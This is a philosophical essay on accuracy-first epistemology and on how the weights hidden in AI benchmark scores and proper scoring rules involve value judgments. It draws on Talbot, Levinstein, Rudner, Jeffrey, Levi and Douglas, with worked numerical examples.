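Aaron Bronfman raised a problem for this reply. The scores may agree that a person's credences are defective but disagree about what would be better. The rain example is enough to show this, if we compare equal weights with a score that gives "no rain" three times the weight of "rain". (It would be odd to weight a proposition and its negation differently, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

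| Credences in rain and no rain | Equal weights: rain | Equal weights: dry | Weights 1 and 3: rain | Weights 1 and 3: dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 2.28 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 1.96 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The second pair of credences dominates the first with equal weights but not with weights of 1 and 3, and the reverse is true of the third pair. No pair dominates the first on both scores, so someone who holds the first pair and hasn't chosen between the scores can't change their credences without risking a worse result on one of them.

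Joyce compares this to a Bostonian who learns that both plausible theories of well-being recommend moving to Australia, though one recommends Sydney and the other Coober Pedy. The Bostonian doesn't know where to go, but does know that Boston isn't the best place to be. Joyce adds that the problem disappears if each context has one correct score, even if nobody knows which it is.

This seems good enough as a defence of coherence, because credences that are defective on every reasonable measure are a problem even if the measures disagree about how to fix them.

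The same reply doesn't help us rank Ana and Ben, or Carla and Dev, because different scores rank each pair differently. Scores give the same ranking only in special cases. If one person's credence is at least as close to the truth on every proposition, and closer on at least one, that person does better on every reasonable score, whatever the weights. This will rarely happen when two language models are compared on thousands of questions, since each model will probably be closer to the truth on some of them.

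Someone who weights all propositions equally can use an easier test. By Schervish's theorem, if one model's total loss is no higher than the other's at every threshold, it does at least as well on every proper score that treats all the propositions alike. An evaluator could check this by plotting both models' losses at thresholds from 0 to 1. If the lines cross, as Carla's and Dev's do at 30%, the ranking depends on which thresholds matter more. *ConfidenceBench* uses an average Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally and all questions equally. Accuracy-first theory permits both choices without requiring either.

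## Can accuracy-first theory let some truths matter more than others?

If the weights are fixed, accuracy-first theory can give a truth about a drug dose more weight than a truth about a film and still imply that incoherent credences are irrational. But the theory has trouble with truths that seem to deserve almost no weight, and with truths whose importance depends on facts that the person forming the credence may not know.

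### Truths that nobody needs

In 1985 the philosopher William Alston described the aim of belief as having a large body of beliefs with a good ratio of truths to falsehoods. By 2005 he had narrowed the aim to true beliefs "about matters of interest and importance". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two versions and explains that the aim is usually narrowed because countless truths are too trivial for anyone to care about. Talbot's *Repugnant Accuracy* cites Alston and Alvin Goldman for the same view and gives examples of trivial truths, such as the number of dust motes on a desk and the phone number a stranger's grandparents had in 1972.

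On this view, some truths have more epistemic value than others, and this value is different from usefulness. Levinstein imagines that Wikipedia rejects a well-researched article on the history of one man's front lawn. Wikipedia does have articles on medieval heresies and quasars, though these hardly help the average reader decide anything. Researchers likewise study the early universe out of curiosity, but nobody studies the number of neutrons in the average cat. Some useful truths also have little epistemic value, such as the result of a coin flip you have bet on.

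### How many faint hunches equal all human wisdom?

Talbot's argument borrows from population ethics. Derek Parfit pointed out that if every life worth living adds value, then for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. He called this the repugnant conclusion. Jennifer Carr noticed that accuracy has the same problem, because if every accurate credence adds value, enough barely accurate credences will outweigh any number of highly accurate ones.

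Suppose we value a credence by how much its Brier score improves on that of a credence of 0.5. Certainty in a truth is then worth 0.25, and a faint hunch, such as a credence of 0.501 in a truth, is worth about 0.001. So 251 of these hunches are worth more than one certainty, and just over 250,000 are worth more than a thousand certainties. Talbot asks us to compare someone who is certain of all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with someone who has only faint hunches about whether particles occupy various random places at random times. With enough hunches, the second person's credences are worth more in total, which is hard to believe.

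Talbot goes through several ways to avoid this result:

- Accuracy might have no positive value, so that credences can only be more or less bad. But then a person who is certain of one truth and has no other credences does better than a person who is nearly certain of every truth about the world.
- Taking the average instead of the total leads to the same absurd comparison.
- Only credences above, say, 0.9 in a truth might have positive value. But then adding enough credences of 0.89 in truths would be worse than adding complete certainty in a falsehood.
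- Each credence might be worth less the more credences a person has. But then learning something true could make a person worse off, by diluting the value of what they already knew.

Talbot concludes that accurate credences on boring topics must have either no value or infinitesimal value, so small that no number of them adds up to the value of one interesting truth. Talbot thinks philosophers of belief can avoid the repugnant conclusion this way but ethicists can't, because the claim seems natural when applied to particles and dust motes but would be monstrous if applied to people. Richard Pettigrew accepts the repugnant conclusion because he considers every way of avoiding it equally implausible. Talbot replies that Pettigrew didn't consider the distinction between interesting and boring topics.

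### What near-worthless truths do to coherence

This solution has a drawback, which Talbot shows with two propositions. A is that intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe. B is that either A is true or a particular spot contains a particle. B is true whenever A is, so a coherent person can't be less confident in B than in A. The table compares the Brier scores (lower is better) of someone who breaks this rule and someone who follows it.

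| | Incoherent: 0.7 in A, 0.4 in B | Coherent: 0.55 in each |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Only B true | 0.85 | 0.505 |
| Both false | 0.65 | 0.605 |
| Both true, and B has no weight | 0.09 | 0.20 |

If A and B have equal weight, the coherent pair scores better in every case, as Joyce's argument requires. But if B is boring, only A counts, and the incoherent pair scores better when A is true.

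No other coherent pair dominates the incoherent one either. When B is boring, a pair with a credence in A above 0.7 scores worse if A is false, and a pair with a credence below 0.7 scores worse if A is true. A coherent pair that keeps 0.7 for A must raise B to at least 0.7. If B never has any weight, that change doesn't improve the score, and if B has even infinitesimal weight, it makes the score worse when B is false. (Talbot excludes the case where B matters only when it is true, since everyone would then do best by being certain of B regardless of the evidence.)

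A small but ordinary weight would restore the argument for coherence. If B always has a thousandth of the weight of A, replacing both credences with about 0.6997 improves the score in all three cases. But enough hunches would then still outweigh human wisdom, although it would take a thousand times as many. The theory can avoid the repugnant conclusion or rule out every incoherent set of credences, but no choice of weight seems to achieve both.

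One reply is that people can't be sure which topics are boring, so coherence is still their best bet. Talbot answers that calculating the best bet requires credences about which topics are boring. Those credences are mostly boring too, so the theory can't yet explain why they should be coherent. Another reply is that people misjudge importance so often that they should treat every topic as interesting. Whether that's true depends on the person and their surroundings. If only one proposition in 10,000 is interesting, someone who mistakes 99% of the interesting ones for boring ones will still be right almost every time they call something boring.

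Talbot's argument does not affect the case for coherence when all the propositions are bound to be interesting. But Talbot thinks such sets of propositions are rare, and the theory was supposed to cover all sets of propositions.

### When importance depends on other facts

Levinstein's objection, which doesn't assume that any truths are worthless, starts from the observation that how much a truth matters often depends on what else is true. For example, Robert Caro has written thousands of pages about Lyndon Johnson, who nearly lost a Senate election before becoming US president. If Johnson had lost that election, his boyhood relationship with his father would hardly be worth knowing about.

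Levinstein proves that no score can take account of this and also have four properties that the theory usually relies on:

- It is additive, meaning that the total is the sum of the scores for individual credences.
- It is truth-directed, meaning that moving credences closer to the truth, and none further away, always improves the total.
- It is differentiable, meaning roughly that the score changes smoothly as a credence changes.
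- It is proper.

To see what goes wrong, suppose an astronomer has a credence of 0.5 in X, the proposition that a distant planet has an ocean. Life on the planet would need an ocean, and the astronomer thinks life has an even chance if there is one. Whether X is true matters three times as much if the planet has life.

| Case | Probability | Weight of X | Penalty for a credence of x in X |
|---|---|---|---|
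| Ocean and life | 25% | 3 | 3(1 − x)² |
| Ocean, no life | 25% | 1 | (1 − x)² |
| No ocean | 50% | 1 | x² |

The astronomer expects a credence of x to receive a penalty of

0.25 × 3(1 − x)² + 0.25 × (1 − x)² + 0.5 × x² = (1 − x)² + 0.5x²

This is 0.375 when x is 0.5, but falls to its minimum of 0.333 when x is 2/3. So although the evidence supports 0.5, the astronomer expects to do best by reporting 2/3.

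More generally, if a person has a credence of p in X, and the average weight of X is a in the cases where it is true and b in the cases where it is false, then

best report = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

For the astronomer, a is 2 and b is 1. The formula is the same for every strictly proper score, so switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score wouldn't help.

The distortion can also make the best set of reports incoherent. If the more specific propositions "ocean and life" and "ocean, no life" have fixed weights, the astronomer should report 0.25 for each, but those figures add up to 0.5 rather than 0.67. And an astronomer who adopted the credence of 0.67, while still giving life an even chance if there is an ocean, would then expect 0.8 to score better, and after adopting 0.8 would expect the same of 0.89. Their credence would keep moving towards certainty without their learning anything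 about the planet.

The proof makes a simple change to an example like this one. Suppose the astronomer becomes more hopeful about life and now gives 40% to "ocean and life" and 10% to "ocean, no life". The credence in an ocean is still 0.5, but the best report rises to 0.72. Under a proper score, the best report would have to be 0.5 both times. Levinstein shows that the best report can shift like this whenever X has different weights in two cases that agree on whether X is true. Moving a little probability from one case to the other changes the average weight, and therefore the best report, without changing the credence in X. Because the score is additive, the rest of the total can't cancel out this shift.

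The theorem doesn't apply if the weight depends only on whether X itself is true. Levinstein's example is the proposition that the solar system has exactly eight planets, which might matter a lot if there are eight and very little if there are 10,000. Schervish's method of building scores from decision thresholds can handle at least some such cases. If the weight on decisions with threshold t is (1 − t)², the penalty for being certain and wrong is three times as large when the proposition is true as when it is false, and the score is still proper.

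A benchmark designer who asks models for probabilities faces the same restriction. Suppose the designer asks how likely it is that a patient's infection is bacterial, and triples the weight of cases where the bacteria turn out to be resistant to the usual drugs. A model that assigns a 50% probability to a bacterial infection, and 25% to a resistant one, would do best to report 67% for a bacterial infection. The designer could avoid this by asking a separate question about resistant infections and giving it a high fixed weight.

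### Can the theory give something up?

Levinstein thinks the theory must keep truth-directedness, because the theory is based on the value of closeness to the truth, and must also keep propriety, because the argument for coherence depends on it. That leaves two options.

One option is to deny that importance varies with the facts. Levinstein finds this implausible, because how bosons and fermions interact is worth knowing only in a world that contains them. The other is to give up additivity, so that the value of one credence can depend on how accurate the others are. Levinstein objects that the best-known measures are all additive, and that nobody had shown that a non-additive score could both reflect changing importance and support the usual arguments. Dropping additivity also seems to address the wrong problem. Someone's certainty that Johnson was born in Texas counts for more because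 Johnson became president, whatever else that person believes.

A later reply to Levinstein accepts the theorem but drops its assumption that we start with a proper score and multiply it by varying weights. The reply first adjusts the credence by exactly the amount that the weights would distort it. In the astronomer's case, the score treats a report of 0.5 as if it were 0.67, leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and adjusts the values in between to fit. The best report is then 0.5 again, and the score satisfies all four conditions while letting importance vary.

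However, the adjustment depends on how probable each case is. With the astronomer's original probabilities, a credence of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.33 if the planet has an ocean and life. With the more hopeful probabilities, the same credence receives a penalty of 0.23, although the planet and the weight are unchanged. The reply concedes that needing these probabilities is a demanding assumption. This dependence also makes it hard to see the penalty as a measure of how close a credence is to the truth, since that shouldn't depend on anyone's opinion about life on the planet.

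### Importance as a guide to inquiry

A better defence is that we should use importance to choose which questions to investigate, and accuracy to decide what to believe about them. The astronomer who cares about oceans with life in them has a reason to book more telescope time, but no reason to raise a credence that already fits the evidence.

An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this division. Someone might come across excellent evidence about how often the letter "y" appears in the seventeenth space of a line in part of an article. Nobody needs to know this, but believing what the evidence supports is still rational, and believing the opposite is not. If the aim of belief covered only interesting matters, as in Alston's later version, this difference would be hard to explain.

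The same division helps with Talbot's argument. Arguments for coherence compare only credences in the same propositions, so they don't require weighing human wisdom against hunches about particles. A person with incoherent credences about dull matters could be more accurate about them whatever the facts are, even if the improvement isn't worth the effort.

Talbot and Levinstein would both say that this gives up too much. Talbot imagines a measure of how many minutes a person spends watching paint dry. We could work out rules for maximising it, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to follow them. The rules of rational belief need a better foundation. Levinstein makes a similar point about jobs. If one job pays more than another whatever happens, it doesn't follow that you should take it, because you may also care about free time. Likewise, if accuracy is worth more on some matters than on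 others, showing that incoherent credences are always less accurate doesn't show that they are always worse.

These objections weaken the claim that unweighted accuracy measures everything of epistemic value. They do much less damage to the narrower claim that one must be coherent to be as accurate as possible about whatever questions one has taken up. That claim seems worth keeping, and comparing closeness to the truth isn't as arbitrary as counting minutes of wet paint. But an evaluator who accepts the narrower claim still needs another basis for weighting different questions.

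### One falsehood for ten truths

Even when all truths have equal weight, adding up accuracy can favor believing a falsehood about one thing if that makes beliefs about other things more accurate. The philosopher Hilary Greaves invented a case to show this, and Konek and Levinstein describe it in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* in order to answer it. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is x, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out to play.

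If Emily believes her eyes and sets x at 1, each of the ten children has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do is a credence of 0.5 for each, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in all. If she instead becomes certain that the first child isn't there, she gets a penalty of 1 for that mistake, but all ten are sure to come out, and she can be certain of that with no further penalty. Her total falls from 2.5 to 1, yet it seems crazy to call this rational.

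Giving some truths more weight does little to rule out such trades. If the visible child counts for more than two and a half times as much as each of the others, Emily scores better by believing what she sees, but enough extra children in the summerhouse would make the false belief score better again. The logarithmic score would also change the numbers, because it gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood, so Emily would have to stop short of certainty. But Konek and Levinstein accept that for any measure of accuracy, someone could devise a case in which giving up accuracy about one thing improves the total score.

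They answer that we can judge either Emily's credences or the act of adopting them. They explain the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine but the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. Beliefs are like the detective's notes, which are good if they match what happened, whatever they might cause later.

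On this view, if accuracy is all Emily wants, taking the bribe is the best thing for her to do, but the credences that result would be irrational. She can see the child, so she can tell that denying its presence doesn't fit the world. This is a convincing answer to Greaves's case, and it fits the idea that credences should respond to evidence. But it means that rational belief is no longer simply whatever brings about the most accuracy. A person can raise total accuracy by acting on the world, and on this view that kind of gain doesn't count in favour of a belief.

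### Experiments that made scientists less accurate

Konek and Levinstein's answer doesn't help when nobody is offering a bribe and a scientist just learns from an experiment. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) argues that real scientific progress often counts as a step backwards under the Brier score.

Their main example is the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light in two directions. Physicists at the time thought that light travelled through a substance called the ether. The experiment counted against the theory that the Earth moves through a stationary ether, but it didn't distinguish the truth, that there is no ether, from the theory that the Earth drags the ether along with it.

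Lewis and colleagues suppose that a well-informed physicist began with credences of 0.04 in no ether, 0.48 in a dragged ether and 0.48 in a stationary one. Ruling out the stationary ether raises the credences in no ether and a dragged ether in proportion, to about 0.08 and 0.92. The physicist has dropped a false theory and become more confident of the true one, but the Brier score worsens from 1.38 to 1.69. Most of the freed credence went to the other false theory, and squaring the errors penalizes a large credence in one falsehood more than the same amount spread over two.

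They find the same pattern in other episodes, again with credences that they consider plausible for the time.

| Finding | Credence in the truth | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey: the liver doesn't continuously produce blood | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| Michelson and Morley: no stationary ether | 0.04 → 0.08 | 1.38 → 1.69 |
| Foucault: light isn't made of Newton's particles | 0.04 → 0.05 | 1.54 → 1.81 |
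| Semmelweis: bad air doesn't cause childbed fever | 0.01 → 0.05 | 1.66 → 1.81 |
| Later studies: the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.555 → 0.562 |

Only Harvey's result improves the score. In the vaccine example, the remaining false theory, that autism has no environmental causes at all, ends with a credence of only 0.53. So the problem can arise even when someone doesn't end up nearly certain of a falsehood, although the change in this example is tiny.

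The natural defence is that the physicist was unlucky. Before the experiment, the physicist expected a Brier score of about 0.54 and could expect the experiment to lower it to about 0.07 on average. The experiment had a 48% chance of settling the matter completely in favour of the stationary ether. On this defence, it was an excellent bet that turned out badly because the physicist had thought the truth unlikely. Lewis and colleagues accept that updating on the evidence was rational, but they think it is wrong to call the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment a mishap.

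That depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A physicist who is 92% confident of a false theory is badly wrong about the ether, and it isn't absurd to say so while admiring the experiment. The verdict also depends on which propositions count. Suppose we also score two predictions that the experiment settled, each of which went from a credence of 0.52 to certainty. Each lowers the total by 0.23, and together they more than offset the rise of 0.31. Lewis and colleagues consider such extra propositions in Foucault's case. They reply that scientists may also have become more confident of false ones, and that there is no reason to expect the balance always to favour the accuracy score.

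Changing the score doesn't easily solve the problem. On the additive logarithmic score, the physicist's total also gets worse, from about 4.5 to 5.1. On a simpler logarithmic score, which depends only on the credence in the true theory, all five findings would count as progress. But anyone who is certain of every theory at once would get a perfect score, so it can't support the argument for coherence.

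Jeffrey Dunn and Miriam Schoenfield suggest using weights instead. Semmelweis thought that doctors carried particles from corpses to their patients on their hands. He was wrong about the particles, but he was right that hands spread the disease, so his theory was closer to the truth than the bad air theory. If we put all the weight on two basic questions, whether hands spread the disease and whether microbes cause it, the score improves from 3.26 to 1.96. Dunn recommends also giving the other propositions a small weight, to keep the score proper.

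The same method fails in Foucault's case. If the basic questions are whether light comes in separate units and whether it behaves as a wave, Newton's theory and the wave theory each get one right, and the score still gets worse, from 1.31 to 1.90. In the ether case, the questions aren't independent, because the Earth can't drag an ether that doesn't exist. The method also needs someone to decide which questions are basic, and Miller's weather example shows how much can depend on that decision.

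Schoenfield thinks such weights are compatible with accuracy-first theory, because they only express how much a person cares about being accurate on each proposition. Lewis and colleagues leave open whether that description is right, but point out that considerations of accuracy don't determine the weights.

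## Are the choices behind a score really value judgments?

The charge that an accuracy score conceals value judgments combines three claims: every score gives weights to propositions, choosing the weights is a value judgment, and people who rely on the score can't see that anyone made that judgment. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two, for instance by holding that the weights merely describe what users ask.

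### Does every score have weights?

The claim about weights is close to a mathematical truth. A score that covers more than one proposition has to combine the results, and any rule for combining them determines how much a mistake on each one lowers the score. Some rules aren't weighted averages. On the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, a model gets no credit for a family of prompts if any of its sixteen answers is wrong, so the effect of a mistake depends on the other fifteen answers, but the rule still determines that effect.

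Statisticians can describe a score without mentioning weights. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, ask what scientists can infer from benchmarks. They distinguish a model's average error on the test from its expected error, the average it would have on new items drawn from the same source. If the source contains several kinds of question, then

expected error = Σ (chance of drawing kind k) × (error rate on kind k)

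The chances here are weights under another name.

### How sure does a grader have to be?

The best-known argument that factual inquiry requires value judgments is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

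The formula for when a model should answer also applies to Rudner's examples. If wrongly accepting a claim is p times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, accepting it is better when its probability is above p ÷ (1 + p). If p is 1 for the buckles and 999 for the drug, the thresholds are 50% and 99.9%.

A grader has to accept or reject each claim in a reply by marking it as supported or unsupported. Suppose a reply makes 100 claims, and the evidence gives 60 of them a 95% chance of being true, 30 a 70% chance and 10 a 20% chance. A grader who accepts anything above 50% reports a precision of 90%, while one who requires 90% reports a precision of 60%. Worry about letting falsehoods through is a reason to be strict, and worry about failing a model unfairly is a reason to be lenient.

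Rudner deliberately avoided arguing that scientists make value judgments when they choose which problems to study. Opponents could answer that this choice comes before the science and isn't part of it. Choosing the questions for a test looks much like choosing a research problem. So Rudner's argument applies to how graders mark answers and how large the penalty for an error is, but it doesn't directly apply to how much questions about film should count relative to questions about drug doses.

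### The physician and the veterinarian

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician who may inject a child needs to be surer of this than a veterinarian who may inject a monkey. A single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis can't suit both of them, but each can apply their own threshold to a probability.

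This works well for marking claims. The evaluator with 100 claims doesn't have to accept any of them, because adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of true ones:

60 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.2 = 80

The evaluator can report an expected precision of 80% without deciding how sure is sure enough, provided that the probabilities are well calibrated.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view. Another difficulty is that textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability.

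The philosopher Heather Douglas later argued that Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, replies that the series is short in practice. Researchers can estimate the probability of a result, then of the statistical assumptions behind it, then of the measurements behind those, and stop. That seems right, although stopping means treating any remaining doubt as too small to matter. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, also partly sides with Jeffrey, claiming that the argument from inductive risk fails to show that an idealised scientist must make non-epistemic value judgments.

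Jeffrey's reply helps much less when an evaluator has to publish one number for a whole test. The hypothesis about the vaccine is a single proposition, so the same probability serves both the physician and the veterinarian. A score averages over many propositions, and the two readers ask about different ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about children's medicine right and 60% of questions about animal medicine. A test with equal numbers of each gives it 75%, which is wrong for both readers, and no other mix can be right for both. Jeffrey's argument against accepting a hypothesis on everyone's behalf therefore also applies to publishing one score for everyone. It implies that an evaluator should publish the two figures separately or calculate a different score for each reader.

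Evaluators don't always have that freedom, since an employer or client may insist on a single figure. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by generalising Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results.

### Caution without morality

Isaac Levi rejected both Jeffrey's view and Rudner's. He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but can do so without making moral judgments. He held that inquirers want both truth and relief from agnosticism. *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (Levi 1962) defends the view that accepting a hypothesis needn't mean acting on it. For example, someone can accept that a particle exists without any practical aim.

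As Henschen explains it, Levi's inquirer wants only the truth. They don't hope that a particular hypothesis will turn out to be true, and they don't regard one error as more serious than another. Levi argues that they can still demand strong evidence without treating accepting a falsehood as worse than rejecting a truth, because an inquirer who lacks strong evidence can suspend judgment, which isn't an error. The amount of evidence they demand then measures their caution in the search for truth, and it needn't reflect a view about who might get hurt.

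A benchmark designer could defend a penalty for wrong answers in the same way. On this defence, the penalty of 1 in *AA-Omniscience* reflects a degree of caution, and "I don't know" scores zero because suspending judgment is neither a success nor a mistake. This is a good epistemic reason to have a penalty, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty should be, and the order of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon reverses at a penalty of about 0.54. Two designers who care only about truth could disagree about which model comes first because one is more cautious than the other.

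In *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Audi (1982) argues that adopting a standard of evidence involves evaluation, but that Rudner did not show that the evaluation has to be moral. A scientist might accept that a drug isn't toxic and still decide, as a responsible person, that the evidence doesn't justify putting it into general use. So anyone who says that a score depends on value judgments should allow that some of those values may be purely epistemic.

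Levi also held that scientists who are committed to their profession's standards of inference need make no further value judgments. An evaluator who gives every question the same weight because that is the custom could make the same argument. This is a fair defence of the individual evaluator, but it doesn't explain why the profession should have that custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that value judgments may be implicit in how a scientific community sets its standards. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels of statistical significance, which came into use without a strict theoretical justification.

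The philosopher Torsten Wilholt objects that Levi's picture of inquiry is unrealistically pure. Henschen mostly concedes this but argues that the impurities may be practical considerations that don't involve value judgments, and gives the discovery of the Higgs boson as an example. Physicists go on to study the properties of any new particle, so a false discovery would misdirect their research. One could fairly say that calling wasted research bad is a value judgment too, but it is very different from the moral judgments Rudner had in mind.

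### One rat's tissue sample

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the risk of error arises well before anyone accepts a hypothesis. Douglas discusses studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Researchers must choose a level of statistical significance, pathologists must decide which tissue samples are cancerous, and someone must interpret the results. A mistake at any stage could lead to regulation that is too weak to protect the public or needlessly expensive for industry.

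Douglas thinks values have an indirect role, which is to determine how much risk of each kind of error is acceptable. Douglas doesn't count them as evidence, since wanting dioxins to be safe doesn't make it more likely that they are.

Henschen gives an example with invented numbers. Researchers expose 100 rats to dioxin and leave another 100 unexposed, and pathologists find cancer in 25 of the exposed rats and 15 of the others. If dioxin had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time, so the result passes a 5% significance level but fails a 1% level. The result depends just as much on the pathologists' judgments. If they had judged one borderline sample from the exposed rats to be harmless, the count would have been 24 against 15, and the result would have narrowly failed the 5% level too.

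Graders also face borderline cases, such as an answer of "about 20 million" when the answer key has 19.1 million. Suppose a model answers 70 questions clearly right and 20 clearly wrong, and the other 10 are borderline. A lenient grader reports 80% and a strict one 70%, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the grader was lenient or strict. Douglas makes the same complaint about risks that scientists take before decision-makers see the results.

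Betz (*In defence of the value free ideal*, 2013) answers that researchers can avoid such value judgments by stating their uncertainties and wording their findings carefully. The evaluator could report that the model got between 70% and 80% right, which is true however the evaluator marks the borderline answers. Henschen suggests a similar range for the pathologists. Betz also appeals to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Stephen John replies, in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, that the panel still has to "translate" claims.

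Betz's method seems to deal well with borderline answers. It helps much less with weights, because weights aren't a kind of uncertainty. Suppose the answer key is perfect, no answer is borderline, and the test has so many questions that luck doesn't matter. A model that is better on film can lead when every question counts equally and trail when the topics count equally, even though there is no error to hedge against. The argument from inductive risk is therefore a good argument about penalties and marking, but anyone who thinks weights depend on values needs a different argument.

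### A plain fact about a stated test

Defenders of neutrality can also say that a score is a fact. GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and that is true whatever anyone thinks is important. The percentage gives every question equal weight, but that weighting is part of what it describes. A country's average income is likewise a fact, even though it counts every person equally.

Freiesleben and Zezulka take a similar view of what a score means by itself. They write that benchmark scores at best measure performance relative to a specific dataset and problem, and that any further conclusion needs extra assumptions. To make those assumptions explicit, they borrow from validity theory, which psychologists developed to justify conclusions from tests such as intelligence tests. Their procedure has four steps:

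1. State exactly what you want to infer from the score.
2. List the conditions that would make the inference valid.
3. Collect evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Limit the inference to what the evidence supports.

One of their case studies is ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting pictures into categories. To conclude from ImageNet scores that the field has made progress on image classification, researchers have to assume that success on ImageNet carries over to other collections of pictures and that the benchmark is a good stand-in for image classification in general.

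A law firm could apply the procedure to *AA-Omniscience*. Suppose it wants to infer that one model will give its staff fewer wrong answers than another. It has to assume that the staff will ask questions similar to the test's, in similar proportions, that the answer key is right, and that the models will behave the same way under the firm's instructions. The firm can check the first assumption against a sample of its staff's questions. If half of them are about court procedure, which the test might barely cover, the firm should limit its conclusion to the other half.

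All of those assumptions are factual. The firm needs a value judgment only when it moves from "this model makes fewer mistakes" to "this model is better for us". Freiesleben and Zezulka also follow a version of validity theory in which validity is a property of how someone interprets or uses a score, not of the test. A defender of neutrality can use this view to argue that critics are really objecting to what people do with the score.

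The defender can go further and choose weights that describe something of interest. If a company draws a random sample of its users' questions, the share a model gets right estimates how often those users get right answers. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test can support this kind of estimate if the test data are independent of the models, which rules out training on them, the questions are independent draws from the same source, and there are enough of them. SimpleQA and *AA-Omniscience* can't support such an estimate for everyday use, because their designers wrote and filtered the questions instead of drawing them from what users ask. But a test that met the conditions could give film 80% of the weight because 80% of users' questions were about film, even if no one thought film was important.

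### Frequency or harm?

Weighting questions by how often users ask them, rather than by how much harm a wrong answer could do, is itself a choice. If users asked 990 questions about film and 10 about drug doses, weighting by frequency would make film count for 99% of the score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about film | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong answers about doses | 5 | 0 |
| All wrong answers | 55 | 70 |
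| Total harm if a dose error is 100 times as bad | 550 | 70 |

Model A is right more often (94.5% against 93%), but Model B does less harm if a dose error is more than four times as bad as a film error.

The defender can reasonably reply that reporting a frequency isn't the same as preferring it. A's 55 wrong answers don't imply that A is better than B. The harm could be a fact too, if the company measured it in, say, extra days in hospital. Both numbers would then be true, and they wouldn't contradict each other.

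But someone still has to decide which number to put at the top of the leaderboard, and that decision doesn't follow from facts about users. There is also more than one way to calculate the frequency. If one person asks 900 questions and a hundred others ask one each, counting by question gives that person 90% of the weight, while counting by person gives them about 1%.

Frequencies also depend on what people already think of a model. If users heard that model A was unreliable about doses and stopped asking about them, its score would rise from 94.5% to 94.9% even though the model had not improved.

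This doesn't mean that every designer makes a value judgment. Some choose weights for convenience, and some don't notice that they have chosen any. Similarly, Rudner left it to psychology and sociology to determine whether scientists actually make value judgments as they work. Rudner's claim was about what an adequate account of scientific method has to include. The comparable claim about benchmarks is that anyone who wants to justify using one set of weights over another for a purpose has to say what matters for that purpose. This is much easier to defend than a claim about what designers think.

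### Could importance be objective?

Philip Kitcher's argument about science bears directly on weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that there are far too many truths nobody has any reason to want, such as the total number of offside positions in a minor football competition. The aim of science is to find "significant truths", those worth pursuing in view of our cognitive, practical and social goals, and deciding which truths those are takes value judgments. A test designer also has to choose among too many truths, because a test has room for only a few thousand.

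Kitcher also argues that researchers keep choosing their questions throughout the research, deciding in light of their results whether to continue or try something else. This makes it harder to dismiss the choice of test questions as a step that comes before measurement. SimpleQA's annotators looked at models' answers before deciding whether to keep a question, so early results helped determine what the test measured.

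Some truths might be objectively more important than others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes subjective value, which depends on satisfying people's desires, from objective value, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If importance were objective, the safe dose of a drug could matter more than the title of a film even if everyone preferred film trivia. A test with the wrong weights would then be mistaken in much the same way as a test with a wrong answer key.

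If there were an objective answer to which truths matter more, some choices of weights would be correct, and weights wouldn't be just a matter of taste. But choosing them would still be a value judgment, because it means judging that some truths matter more than others, whether or not that question has an objective answer.

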